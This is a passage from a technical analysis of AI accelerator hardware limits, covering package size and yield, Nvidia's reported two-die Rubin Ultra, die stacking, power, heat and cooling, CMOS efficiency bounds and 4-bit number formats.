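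Larger packages won't necessarily keep today's balance between compute and memory. Blackwell and Rubin have four HBM stacks per compute die, but TSMC's 14-reticle example has two, with 20 stacks for 10 dies. It could have five times the peak compute of a two-die package but only 2.5 times as many memory stacks. At four stacks per die, 20 stacks would support five dies.

#### Losses in assembly

Each component added to a package is another possible point of failure. Design & Reuse's *TSMC Highlights 2nm and Advanced Packaging Progress* (2026) reports that TSMC puts the yield of its 5.5-reticle packages, meaning the share that work, at more than 98%. If a factory hypothetically attached each die or memory stack successfully 99.8% of the time, and one failure ruined the package, each added component would multiply the yield by 0.998.

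| Package | Components | Working packages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 compute dies, 8 HBM stacks | 10 | 98.0% |
| 4 compute dies, 16 HBM stacks | 20 | 96.1% |
| 10 compute dies, 20 HBM stacks | 30 | 94.2% |

Losses of 6% would be expensive, since each failure would waste ten good compute dies, but they wouldn't make the design impossible. This calculation leaves out warping, which happens because silicon and organic materials expand by different amounts when heated. A bend that hardly matters across a small package can pull connections apart across a large one, so the chance of failure per component would rise with package size.

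#### Round wafers and square packages

TSMC builds CoWoS packages on round layers the size of a 300-millimetre wafer, or about 82 reticles in area. The Nvidia film described in the first section shows 16 Blackwell packages on one layer. At 3.3 reticles each, they cover about 64% of it. Only three square packages of 14 reticles would fit, covering about 51%. These three would hold 30 compute dies, compared with 32 in the 16 Blackwell packages, so a packaging factory could process nearly as many compute dies while producing less than a fifth as many accelerators.

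Rectangular panels can be larger than round wafers and waste less space at the edges. TSMC is developing a panel version of CoWoS called CoPoS, but it doesn't expect panels to replace CoWoS soon for the largest AI processors (Shilov, 2026, *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon*). The article also reports that TSMC's wafer-based methods can scale to 58 large dies in one package.

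### Intel's alternative

Intel also connects dies with small silicon bridges, but embeds them in the organic base of the package. The newest version of this design, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges so that power can reach the dies directly instead of spreading sideways around each bridge. Intel claims this reduces voltage loss by 68% to 80%, according to *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026).

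Intel has validated its finest EMIB-T connections on packages with two reticles of silicon and aims to certify 4.5 reticles by the end of 2026. It has also shown a test package measuring 240 by 240 millimetres, or about 67 reticles. That figure covers the whole base of the package, including areas that carry no silicon, so it isn't comparable with TSMC's 14 or 40. By the same measure, Intel's existing Granite Rapids server processor is almost nine reticles. Ahmad and colleagues saw severe warping in the 240-millimetre sample.

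They still consider EMIB-T the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large accelerators and expect Google to use it in a future TPU. But they think Intel is behind TSMC in several areas, including the circuits that steady the power supply inside a package.

### Processors as large as a wafer

An accelerator can already be as large as a wafer. Cerebras has sold such processors since 2019. Its WSE-3, introduced in 2024, covers about 46,000 square millimetres, or 54 times the reticle limit, and has 4 trillion transistors, 19 times as many as Blackwell. The factory still prints the wafer one field at a time, but also prints wires across the gaps where a saw would normally cut the dies apart. A wafer always has some defects, so Cerebras includes spare processing cores and routes data around the faulty ones.

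The design limits memory capacity. The WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of SRAM spread over the wafer and no HBM stacks, so large models need external memory or several wafers. Because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking, a successor on a newer process couldn't easily gain much capacity without taking area from the arithmetic circuits.

TSMC's SoW-X would reach a similar size by combining separate dies. The factory would cut up ordinary wafers, test the dies and place the good ones, along with dense memory (HBM), on a layer as large as a wafer. It would have to assemble many more connections as a result. Either machine might count as one accelerator under a cap on packages.

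### Did Nvidia cancel the four-die Rubin Ultra?

Nvidia planned Rubin Ultra as its next increase in silicon per package. Tirumala and Wong's 2024 roadmap showed it in 2027 with 12 HBM stacks, compared with 8 for Rubin. In March 2025, Nvidia announced a larger version with four dies, each at the reticle limit, 16 HBM stacks and peak 4-bit performance of 100 petaFLOP/s.

Nvidia repeated the four-die plan a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray, the world's first AI GPU* describes a server tray that Nvidia displayed for packages with four compute dies and a terabyte of memory. Nvidia planned to put 144 of these packages in a new rack called Kyber.

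#### Reports of a two-die design

Doubts appeared within weeks, when TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026), published on 1 April, relayed a report from Taiwan's *Commercial Times* that factories were still planning for two dies. Four dies would have needed a package of 7.5 to 8 reticles, which would have considerably affected yield and cost. The newspaper also reported that Nvidia had not cut its total wafer orders.

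At the end of June, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die version of Rubin Ultra because of "manufacturing execution concerns". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* calls the information unofficial and points to the difficulty of connecting four large dies and cooling them along with 16 memory stacks. The replacement would have two compute dies and eight HBM stacks.

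The exact cause is uncertain. Zuhair suggested warping, but TrendForce and Tom's Hardware mention only yield, cost and manufacturing difficulty. These explanations are compatible, since warping lowers yield. The four-die design may also have come too early. The reported package is larger than the 5.5 reticles TSMC can make in 2026 and smaller than the 9.5 it planned for 2027, so Nvidia would have depended on a packaging technology in its first year of production.

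If the reports are right, compute per package may barely grow from 2026 to 2027, because half of the announced 100 petaFLOP/s is 50, the same as Rubin's advertised peak with sparsity. Nvidia could still raise the clock rate or improve the dies, and the newer HBM4E memory should improve performance on real workloads.

#### The Kyber rack

In early July, SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had slipped by more than a year, to 2028. The problem was a circuit board that connects the rack's GPUs to its network switches. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) describes it as 78 layers thick and nearly a square metre in area. It would replace more than 20,000 cables. SemiAnalysis also said that Nvidia had dropped a stopgap made of two existing racks back to back, because large customers objected.

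The Kyber delay limits how many accelerators can work closely together, not what one accelerator can compute. A Kyber rack with 144 four-die packages would have linked 576 compute dies, four times as many as the 144 dies in an existing rack with 72 two-die packages.

#### What Nvidia has confirmed

Nvidia's only direct reply in July was "Our roadmap is intact". It gave Tom's Hardware no details when asked, so it's unclear whether it meant the plan it showed in March or a later revision. The headline of *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) describes Nvidia as denying the rumour. Tu's supply-chain sources in Taiwan expected little effect on the company's chip plans.

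Later that month, Huang said reports of delays to Vera Rubin, the 2026 product, were "not true", and it did reach volume production. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, Huang didn't address Kyber, and Nvidia's statement neither confirmed nor denied the report about it.

| | Nvidia's announcements | Analysts and news reports |
|---|---|---|
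| Compute dies per Rubin Ultra package | 4 | 2 |
| HBM stacks per package | 16 | 8 |
| Kyber rack | 2027 | 2028 |
| Reason for any change | None given | Yield, cost and manufacturing difficulty |

As of mid-July 2026, the change to a two-die Rubin Ultra was unconfirmed, but two separate lines of reporting, one from Taiwan and one from SemiAnalysis, agreed on the number of dies. Two dies is therefore the better assumption for 2027, though not a certain one. The reported change is also a reason to treat TSMC's 14-reticle package as the most that an accelerator might use in 2028, rather than a forecast of what Nvidia will ship.

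### Stacking compute dies

Stacking dies also adds silicon, without widening the package. Nvidia plans to do this in Feynman, the generation due in 2028. Heise's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* (2026) reports that Huang confirmed that Nvidia will stack several GPU dies. The lower dies in AMD's stacked accelerators do little arithmetic, so stacking one compute die on another would be new for a large accelerator.

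#### How bonding works

Most packages connect their parts with small bumps of solder. Intel's EMIB-T can place the bumps about 36 micrometres apart, which allows about 770 connections per square millimetre. A spacing of 25 micrometres would allow 1,600. Ahmad and colleagues explain that below this spacing each bump holds so little solder that short circuits and missing connections become much more likely.

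Hybrid bonding joins two pieces of silicon without solder. The factory polishes them until they are extremely flat, then presses them together and heats them so that the copper pads on one join with those on the other. At a spacing of 9 micrometres, this gives more than 12,000 connections per square millimetre. The wires between the dies are also very short, so data can cross with little delay or energy.

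TSMC plans to use its die-stacking technology, SoIC, to offer stacks of two A14 dies in 2029. They would have 1.8 times as many data connections per unit of area as stacks of two N2 dies. A 2029 release would be too late for Nvidia's Feynman, which is planned for 2028, so Feynman will probably use an earlier process.

#### Good dies on bad ones

A stack works only if all its dies work. Suppose 80% of the dies on each wafer are usable and bonding succeeds 98% of the time. If the factory bonded two whole wafers before cutting them up, the dies would be paired at random, and both would be good in only 64% of the stacks. After bonding losses, about 63% of the stacks would work. With three layers, about 49% would.

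Alternatively, the factory can cut and test the dies before bonding them. From 100 dies of each kind, it would get 80 good pairs, of which about 78 would survive bonding. This wastes far fewer good dies, but placing them one at a time is slower, and tests miss some faults. If 2% of the dies that pass are faulty, about 94% of two-die stacks will work instead of 98%. Nvidia can reduce these losses by designing the chip with spare SMs and switching off faulty ones.

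#### What stacking does to compute per package

Stacking dies raises compute per package only if it increases the total silicon in the package. The table compares possible layouts of full-size dies, assuming the same clock rate and circuits in each.

| Layout | Compute dies | Width taken up, in dies | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dies side by side, as in Rubin | 2 | 2 | 1× |
| One stack of two | 2 | 1 | 1× |
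| Two stacks of two | 4 | 2 | 2× |
| Four dies side by side, as first announced for Rubin Ultra | 4 | 4 | 2× |

Two stacks of two dies would provide as much silicon as the original Rubin Ultra in a package about as wide as Rubin's, which would avoid much of the warping problem. But Nvidia hasn't said how many compute dies Feynman will have or how large they will be. Heise notes that the sketch of Feynman on Nvidia's roadmap is much smaller than those of Rubin and Rubin Ultra. If Feynman is a single stack of two dies, stacking won't increase its compute, and any gain will have to come from denser transistors, better circuits or a faster clock.

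Feynman's custom HBM may also free some space. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that the circuits that communicate with HBM take up about 16% of Rubin's compute dies. The chip designer Marvell claims that its custom HBM cuts the area of such circuits by about 60% by moving many of them into the die at the bottom of each memory stack. A similar saving would free almost 10% of a Rubin-sized die, enough to enlarge everything else on it by about 11%. But Heise describes the circuits as moving from the memory stack into the GPU, which would use up space instead.

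Heat may limit the gain from stacking dies more than bonding does. If each die uses the same power as before, two stacks of two dies send about twice as much heat through the same surface as two single dies. If the clock then has to drop by 20% to keep the dies cool, the four dies provide 1.6 times the compute of two dies at full clock, instead of twice as much. According to Heise, chipmakers have not yet found a way to cool the lower dies in mass-produced chips.

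## How much power can one accelerator use and shed as heat?

Nvidia's fastest accelerator used 300 watts in 2017 and uses up to 2,300 in 2026. Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, most of it in about 17 square centimetres of silicon. Extra power explains most of the growth in 16-bit compute per accelerator since the H100. Laboratory cooling methods can remove several times as much heat as Rubin gives off, so power can probably keep rising for some years. Stacked dies are the hardest to cool, because the heat from two dies has to leave through the surface of one.

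### Where the energy of an operation goes

A chip uses energy to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. Both a wire and a transistor's gate store electric charge. The chip fills them to represent a 1 and drains them to represent a 0, and the energy ends up as heat. The power this takes is

switching power = α × C × V² × f

where C is the total capacitance (the charge that the wires and gates hold per volt), V is the supply voltage, f is the clock rate and α is the share of the capacitance that the chip charges in an average cycle.

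Because power grows with the square of voltage, lowering the voltage by 10% cuts power by 19%. Raising the clock rate usually requires a higher voltage. If the two rise in proportion, power grows with the cube of the clock rate, so a chip that runs 10% faster uses 33% more power.

Moving data often takes more energy than calculating with it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects typical energy values. CMOS is the standard technology for digital chips, and pJ stands for picojoules.

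| Step | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation | About 0.15 pJ |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 0.6 pJ |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1–10 pJ |
| Reading one bit from DRAM | About 5 pJ |

Fetching a 16-bit number from DRAM uses about as much energy as 500 operations. At 5 picojoules per bit, running Rubin's HBM at its full 19.2 terabytes per second would take about 770 watts, a third of the accelerator's maximum power. The true figure is probably lower, because HBM sits very close to the compute dies.

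Transistors also leak a little current when they are off. A chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors would waste 520 watts if each leaked as much as an older, flat type of transistor, according to Ho and colleagues. Fin-shaped transistors cut leakage by several orders of magnitude, but leakage still grows as a chip gets hotter and limits how far designers can lower the voltage.

### Dennard scaling and its end

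Until the mid-2000s, Dennard scaling let chips get denser without getting hotter. If every dimension of a transistor shrinks by a factor of k, its capacitance falls by a factor of k, and k² times as many transistors fit into the same area. The table shows the effect on heat.

| | Dennard scaling | Fixed voltage, faster clock | Fixed voltage and clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 1/k | 1/k | 1/k |
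| Voltage | 1/k | 1 | 1 |
| Clock rate | k | k | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 1 | 1/k |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | k² | k |

When transistor density doubles, each transistor's dimensions shrink by a factor k of about 1.4. Under Dennard scaling, the heat from each square centimetre doesn't change. If the voltage stays fixed instead, that heat doubles when the clock speed also rises by k, and rises by about 40% when the clock speed stays the same.

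Voltage stopped falling because transistors don't switch off sharply. At room temperature, lowering the gate voltage by 60 millivolts cuts the current through an ordinary transistor by a factor of ten at best. Lowering the switching threshold by 120 millivolts to allow a lower supply voltage can therefore increase leakage as much as a hundredfold. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, with 0.2 to keep leakage low and 0.3 to deliver enough current. Chips now run at roughly 0.7 volts. Lowering that to 0.5 would roughly halve the energy per switch, but by this estimate, practical chips couldn't go lower.

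Slower growth in transistor density has eased the heat problem somewhat. TSMC's N2 process fits at least 1.15 times as many transistors per unit area as N3E, and the same circuit uses 30% less power at the same speed. A full die on N2 would therefore give off about 20% less heat than one on N3E. The same calculation gives a 10% to 16% reduction from N2 to A14. New processes make accelerators hotter mainly when designers use the gain for a faster clock or busier circuits, as Nvidia did with Rubin.

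### Power ratings from V100 to Rubin

Thermal design power is the sustained power an accelerator's cooling must handle. Nvidia rated the V100 at 300 watts and the A100 at 400. 3DTested's *Nvidia enterprise GPU and CPU roadmaps* lists 700 watts for the H100, 1,200 for the B200 and 1,400 for the B300. The B200's rating depends on the system. A specification list by Sun gives 1,000 watts in ordinary eight-GPU servers and up to 1,200 on the GB200 board.

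#### Is Rubin an 1,800-watt or a 2,300-watt chip?

Chu and colleagues explain that Rubin has two default software power settings for the same hardware, 1,800 and 2,300 watts, and that operators can choose any limit up to 2,300 watts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* described the higher figure as a late increase for higher clocks and faster memory. Nvidia considers the 1,800-watt setting more efficient.

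NVIDIA's product page lists no power rating for a single Rubin GPU, but rack figures support Chu and colleagues' account. Hashrate Index gives about 190 kilowatts for a rack at the lower setting and 230 at the higher one. The difference is about 560 watts for each of the rack's 72 GPUs, close to the expected 500. Chu and colleagues also report that a board with two GPUs and one Vera processor draws about 4,800 watts, enough for 2,300 watts per GPU and 200 for the processor.

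The last 500 watts don't add much speed. If power grows with the cube of the clock rate, 28% more power makes the chip only about 8.5% faster. Rubin's specifications changed in a similar way during development. *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, September 2025) gave Rubin's dense 4-bit peak as 33.3 petaFLOP/s, and the final figure is 35, which is 5% higher.

3DTested lists 3,600 watts for Rubin Ultra, but that figure was for the original four-die design. Analysts now expect a two-die version, which would use 1,800 watts if halving the dies halved the power. Nvidia has not published a rating for that version and could set a higher limit, as it did for Rubin.

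### How much of the growth came from using more power?

Dividing rated power by peak throughput gives the energy per operation. The table uses dense peaks and the highest power setting for each accelerator.

| Accelerator | Rated power (watts) | Energy per 16-bit operation | Energy per 4-bit operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 300 | 2.40 pJ | |
| A100 | 400 | 1.28 pJ | |
| H100 | 700 | 0.71 pJ | |
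| B200 | 1,200 | 0.48 pJ | 0.120 pJ |
| B300 | 1,400 | 0.56 pJ | 0.093 pJ |
| Rubin | 2,300 | 0.58 pJ | 0.066 pJ |

Energy per 16-bit operation stopped falling after the B200. Rubin appears to use about 20% more, though this comparison may overstate the increase. Nvidia sized Rubin's power limit for a chip with twice as much low-precision hardware, and some of that hardware sits idle during 16-bit work, so the chip may draw less than 2,300 watts. Energy per 4-bit operation fell by 45% from the B200 to Rubin, partly because of the wider Tensor Cores.

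Growth in throughput is the product of growth in power and growth in operations per joule, which separates the two sources of progress.

| Annual growth | Throughput | Power | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to H100, 16 bits | 51% | 18% | 28% |
| H100 to Rubin, 16 bits | 42% | 35% | 5% |
| H100 to Rubin, 8 bits | 72% | 35% | 28% |

From the V100 to the H100, efficiency contributed more to throughput growth than power did. From the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit throughput quadrupled while power rose 3.3-fold, so power accounts for about 85% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Even if Rubin could reach its 16-bit peak at 1,800 watts, power's share would be about two-thirds. At 8 bits, power accounts for a little over half of the growth.

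Nvidia's recent flagship chips compare poorly with older trends in efficiency and power. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that efficiency doubled every two years. From the H100, that rate would have given about 5.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule in 2026, but Rubin delivers 1.7 trillion at full power. Meta's in-house MTIA chip already reached up to 2.1 trillion in Epoch's data. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* found that power across all Nvidia data-centre GPUs doubled only every 15 years. The power of Nvidia's flagship has since risen much faster.

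### How concentrated is the heat?

Heat flux is the heat leaving a surface per unit of area. If both of Rubin's compute dies are at the reticle limit of 858 square millimetres and all the heat leaves through them, the average flux is:

1,800 watts ÷ 17.16 cm² = 105 watts per square centimetre

2,300 watts ÷ 17.16 cm² = 134 watts per square centimetre

HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* gives the area of each die as around 800 square millimetres, which would raise the range to 113–144 watts per square centimetre. For comparison, an 18-centimetre ring on an electric hob gives off about 8 watts per square centimetre at 2,000 watts.

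The true average for the compute dies is lower because the memory stacks and the small input-output dies also give off heat. If they account for a third of the total heat, the range is 70 to 89 watts per square centimetre. Rubin could then be consistent with the view of Patel and colleagues, who did not think a related single-die chip, Rubin CPX, could feasibly exceed 100 watts per square centimetre.

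On the same simple measure, flux rose from 37 watts per square centimetre on the V100 to 86 on the H100. Blackwell's second die then let Nvidia raise power per package while lowering the flux to 75 or less. Rubin has no more area than Blackwell, so its extra power raises the flux.

#### Hot spots

Some parts of the chip give off more heat per unit area than others, because arithmetic circuits switch constantly at full load while much of the on-chip memory sits idle in any given cycle. If half the heat comes from a fifth of the area and the average flux is 134 watts per square centimetre, the flux is 335 in that fifth and 84 in the rest.

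Silicon spreads heat sideways, which evens out very small hot spots, but a die is too thin to even out larger ones. The hottest spot limits the whole chip because the transistors there age fastest and make errors first. They also leak more current, which heats the spot further. Designers can spread busy circuits apart, but the wires between them then get longer and use more energy.

### Ways to remove the heat

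The temperature of a chip depends on its coolant and on everything between the two:

chip temperature = coolant temperature + heat flux × thermal resistance

Better cooling lowers the thermal resistance between a chip and its coolant. If the chip can safely reach 95°C and the coolant is at 45°C, the chip can be at most 50°C hotter than the coolant. At 134 W/cm², the thermal resistance can therefore be at most 0.37°C per W/cm².

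The power limit also depends partly on an economic choice about coolant temperature. With coolant at 25°C, the same equipment could remove 40% more heat. Nvidia lets coolant enter at up to 45°C to save energy, because outdoor radiators can then cool it without refrigeration in many climates (Parker 2026, *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*).

#### Air

Air carries far less heat than the same volume of a water-based coolant. Removing 2,300 watts with air that warms by 10 degrees would take about 190 litres of air per second for each accelerator. A water-based coolant would need about 3.5 litres per minute, roughly 3,300 times less volume. Manufacturers still sell air-cooled servers with 1,000-watt B200s, but these need large heat sinks and powerful fans. According to Chu and colleagues, liquid removes about 85% of the heat from each compute tray in racks with 72 Blackwell packages, and air removes the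 rest; Rubin's trays have no fans.

#### Cold plates

A cold plate is a metal block with liquid flowing through it. Heat usually passes from the die through a soft layer of thermal material into a metal lid, then through a second such layer into the plate. Each layer adds thermal resistance. Parker reports that Rubin's coolant, three parts water to one part propylene glycol, enters at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C.

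Chu and colleagues describe how Nvidia improved this path for Rubin. The cold plate's channels are 100 micrometres apart instead of 150, so up to 1.5 times as many fit, which gives more surface to carry heat away. Pushing the liquid through narrower channels takes more pressure. Liquid metal fills the gap between the lid and the plate, and gold plating protects both surfaces from corrosion.

Mechanical problems can undo some cooling gains. Nvidia planned a two-piece lid for better cooling, but DRAMeXchange reports that the company switched to a one-piece lid for now, partly because the package base warps.

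#### Two-phase cooling

A liquid absorbs far more heat when it boils than when it warms. A kilogram of water takes in about 2,260 kilojoules as it turns to steam, more than 50 times as much as when it warms by 10 degrees. Two-phase cooling systems, which boil their coolant, usually use other fluids that boil at lower temperatures and absorb less heat. These systems also have a maximum heat flux. Above it, vapour covers the hot surface and keeps the liquid away, so the surface temperature jumps.

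A vapour chamber is a sealed flat container in which liquid evaporates over the hot spots and condenses elsewhere, spreading the heat over a larger area before a cold plate removes it. Whole servers can also sit in a bath of electrically non-conducting liquid, which may or may not boil. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Driving Immersion Cooling Boom by 2027-28* reports a forecast that Nvidia will adopt such baths after Rubin Ultra.

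#### Microchannel lids

A microchannel lid carries coolant inside it, which removes the separate cold plate and one layer of thermal material. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Liquid Cooling Revolution* presents these lids as a response to conventional liquid cooling nearing its physical limits. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Might Switch Up Cooling Solutions With Next-Gen Rubin Ultra* relayed a rumour that Nvidia was discussing a similar design with suppliers. *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra cooling* (Lee, 2026) reports that by late October 2026 the options for Rubin Ultra were microchannels 0.1 millimetres wide or vapour chambers.

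Operators could also remove the lid and cool the die more directly. The cooling company Frore claims that its cold plate lowers Rubin's temperature by 10°C and can raise performance by 15%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frore claims its LiquidJet can drop Nvidia Rubin GPU temperatures by 10°C*. The 15% gain seems high for a chip whose clock rate rises so slowly with power.

#### Channels in the silicon

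Etching coolant channels into the back of the die leaves almost no layers between the transistors and the coolant. In 1981, David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease at Stanford used this method to remove 790 watts per square centimetre, while the silicon got 71°C hotter than the incoming water. With 45°C coolant and a 95°C limit, the same thermal resistance, 0.09°C per W/cm², would allow about 555 watts per square centimetre, or 9.5 kilowatts from two full-size dies.

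Microsoft tested the idea on a modern GPU in 2025 and reported that hair-width channels removed heat up to three times better than cold plates and cut the maximum temperature rise in the silicon by 65%. The two figures are consistent, since a 65% smaller rise allows nearly three times as much heat before the silicon reaches the same temperature.

No manufacturer yet sells a large AI accelerator cooled this way. Tuckerman and Pease heated a small test piece evenly, whereas a real die has hot spots. Etching also weakens the silicon, the channels can clog, and a leak could destroy an expensive package. These are manufacturing and reliability problems. Heat removal is unlikely to impose a physical limit on dies placed side by side before power reaches several times Rubin's level.

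### Heat in stacked dies

Placing more dies side by side raises a package's total heat but not its heat flux. At Rubin's power per die, TSMC's planned package with about ten compute dies would use around 11.5 kilowatts, but each die would need no better cooling than it does now. Four such dies in two stacks of two would use only 4.6 kilowatts, but all that heat would have to leave through the surface area of two dies, at an average flux of 268 watts per square centimetre.

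Heat from the lower die also has to cross the upper one. Silicon conducts heat well, but the insulation around the wires and at the bond does not. If these insulating layers are 10 micrometres thick in total and conduct 1.5 watts per metre per degree, a flux of 134 watts per square centimetre makes the lower die about 9 degrees hotter. That would use up almost a fifth of the 50-degree margin in the earlier example. Heat also constrains nearby memory, because DRAM loses its charge faster when hot and needs more frequent refreshing.

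Halving the power of each die keeps the flux at Rubin's level. If power grows with the cube of the clock rate, the clock then falls by about 21%, close to the 20% in the previous section's example. Stacking can therefore still raise compute per accelerator by about 60% without better cooling. The clock falls less if the lower die holds circuits that are less busy, such as caches.

### Delivering thousands of amperes

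Current is power divided by voltage. Chu and colleagues report that converters beside the GPU deliver about 1 volt, so at 2,300 watts Rubin draws roughly 2,300 amperes. The wires lose power as heat in proportion to the square of the current. With a resistance of 10 millionths of an ohm, they would lose 53 watts, and the voltage would drop by 2.3%.

Engineers therefore keep the voltage high until the power is as close to the chip as possible. Rubin's board receives power at 50 volts, so 4,800 watts requires 96 amperes. At the 12 volts that Blackwell's board received, the same power would require 400 amperes and waste 17 times as much energy in the same wires. Delivering power through the back of the wafer shortens the last part of the path.

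Sudden changes in load are also difficult because the converters can't respond immediately. When thousands of arithmetic units start at once, the voltage dips, and if it dips too far, the circuits make errors. Small capacitors close to the die supply charge until the converters respond. According to SemiAnalysis, Intel claims that capacitors inside its packaging bridges reduce the power network's resistance to rapid changes in current by more than 82%.

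Power delivery also limits the gains from lowering the voltage, which is the best way to save energy. If designers halved a chip's voltage and added circuits until it used as much power as before, the current would double and the same wires would waste four times as much power.

### Do accelerators reach their peak speed?

Accelerators monitor their power and temperature, and lower their clock rate, or throttle, when either gets too high. Energy per cycle depends on the workload, so a chip may be able to hold its top clock rate under a light workload but not when every Tensor Core is busy. Patel and colleagues, writing as analysts and not from measurements, describe Nvidia's GPUs as power-limited and expect that it will be very difficult for Rubin CPX to sustain anything close to its peak.

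Nvidia's plans for a model data centre provide further evidence, because the site could not run all its GPUs at full power at once. The company says that 100 megawatts can support the site's 40,000 Rubin GPUs. They would need about 106 megawatts at 190 kilowatts per rack, or 128 at 230 kilowatts, before counting cooling and other equipment. Nvidia's compute totals for the site still count every GPU at its peak performance.

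According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach*, Nvidia's software shifts power to the racks that need it at the moment. The article concludes that the published totals are estimates and that real workloads will probably achieve much less. Under a cap on accelerators, peak FLOP/s can therefore grow faster than usable compute if power and cooling don't keep up.

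Under such a cap, though, operators would have a strong reason to supply the missing power. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run a Rubin GPU at 2,300 watts for five years costs about $10,000. Ho and colleagues estimate the same cost for an H100 at $3,000, a tenth of the GPU's price. If a cap made accelerators scarcer and more expensive, electricity would be a smaller share of the total cost.

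### How efficient can chips become?

In 1961, Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One of Rubin's 4-bit operations uses about 23 million times as much. An operation erases more than one bit, however. If it erases 30, Rubin is still about 760,000 times above the bound. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* similarly estimates that chips could become about a million times more efficient near Landauer's limit. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go further.

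Ordinary CMOS chips will hit other limits long before that. Ho and colleagues estimated the best possible efficiency by adding the energy of transistors and wires:

energy per operation = energy per switch × number of switches + capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × V²

They chose a plausible range for each quantity and sampled the ranges at random many times. An attojoule is a millionth of a picojoule.

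| Quantity | Roughly today | Range at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage | 0.7 volts | 0.1–0.6 volts |
| Capacitance of wires | 200 picofarads per metre | 20–200 picofarads per metre |
| Wire length per transistor | 240 nanometres | 12.5–190 nanometres |
| Energy per transistor switch | | 0.03–1 attojoule |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | | 30–3,000 |

Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction. They assumed that halving the number of bits cuts the energy fourfold, which makes the limit about 207 times the H100's efficiency at 16 bits. By the same method, it is about 170 times Rubin's efficiency at 16 bits and 310 times at 4 bits. Their most pessimistic value for wires, 1.5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, is about what Rubin already achieves at 4 bits, so the real limit must be higher.

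Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) gives a much lower estimate, that conventional CMOS can become only about ten times more efficient. The two estimates may differ because Sandia's refers to the energy used by individual devices, while Ho and colleagues also allow for chips that use fewer transistors per operation. They calculate that the H100 uses about ten times as many as a bare multiplier needs. Tenfold reductions in energy per device and in transistors per operation would together make chips 100 times more efficient.

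If efficiency keeps improving by 28% a year, as it has at 8 bits since the H100, it would take about 23 years to reach Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit at 4 bits. Even if that estimate is five times too high, it would take about 17 years. A tenfold gain would take nine years, so Sandia's device limit, unlike Landauer's bound, could start to constrain efficiency within a decade if design improvements run out.

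The voltage floor will probably matter sooner than any of these. Based on TSMC's stated power savings, a circuit on its 2029 process, A12, could use about 60% less power than on N3P at the same speed. This assumes that A12 improves on A16 as much as A14 improves on N2. The efficiency gain would be up to 19% a year, and part of it will have to come from lower voltage. If voltage stops falling at about 0.5 volts, later gains will depend on shorter wires, simpler circuits and fewer bits per number.

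## How few bits per number can AI training and inference use?

Nvidia has twice doubled peak speed by halving the number of bits per value, from 16 to 8 with Hopper and from 8 to 4 with Blackwell. Developers can now do most of the arithmetic for training large models in 4 bits, losing a little accuracy. The two remaining halvings, to 2 bits and then 1, would probably increase speed less, because a 4-bit multiplier is already smaller than the circuit that adds up its results.

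### How 4 bits can represent a number

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base 2. One bit gives the sign, some bits give the exponent (the power of two to multiply by), and the rest give the mantissa (the digits). Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *INT v.s. FP*, give the rule for most values:

value = (−1)^sign × 1.mantissa × 2^(exponent − bias)

The bias is a fixed number that allows negative powers. The leading 1 takes up no storage because almost every value has it. If all the exponent bits are 0, the leading digit is 0, which lets the format represent zero and very small numbers.

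More exponent bits give a wider range, and more mantissa bits give finer steps. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits. BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, has 8 and 7. The usual 8-bit format has 4 and 3, written E4M3, and the 4-bit format has 2 and 1, written E2M1. With so few bits, it's possible to list everything E2M1 can represent:

| Exponent bits | Mantissa bit 0 | Mantissa bit 1 |
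|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 11 | 4 | 6 |

The sign bit turns these eight values into 16 codes: ±0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. Since +0 and −0 are the same number, one code is wasted. *Learning from Students* (2024) notes that this is 6.25% of the codes at 4 bits but 0.4% at 8. Giving the spare code a useful value often improved accuracy, but one version made the multiply-and-add circuit 28% larger.

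#### Sharing a scale

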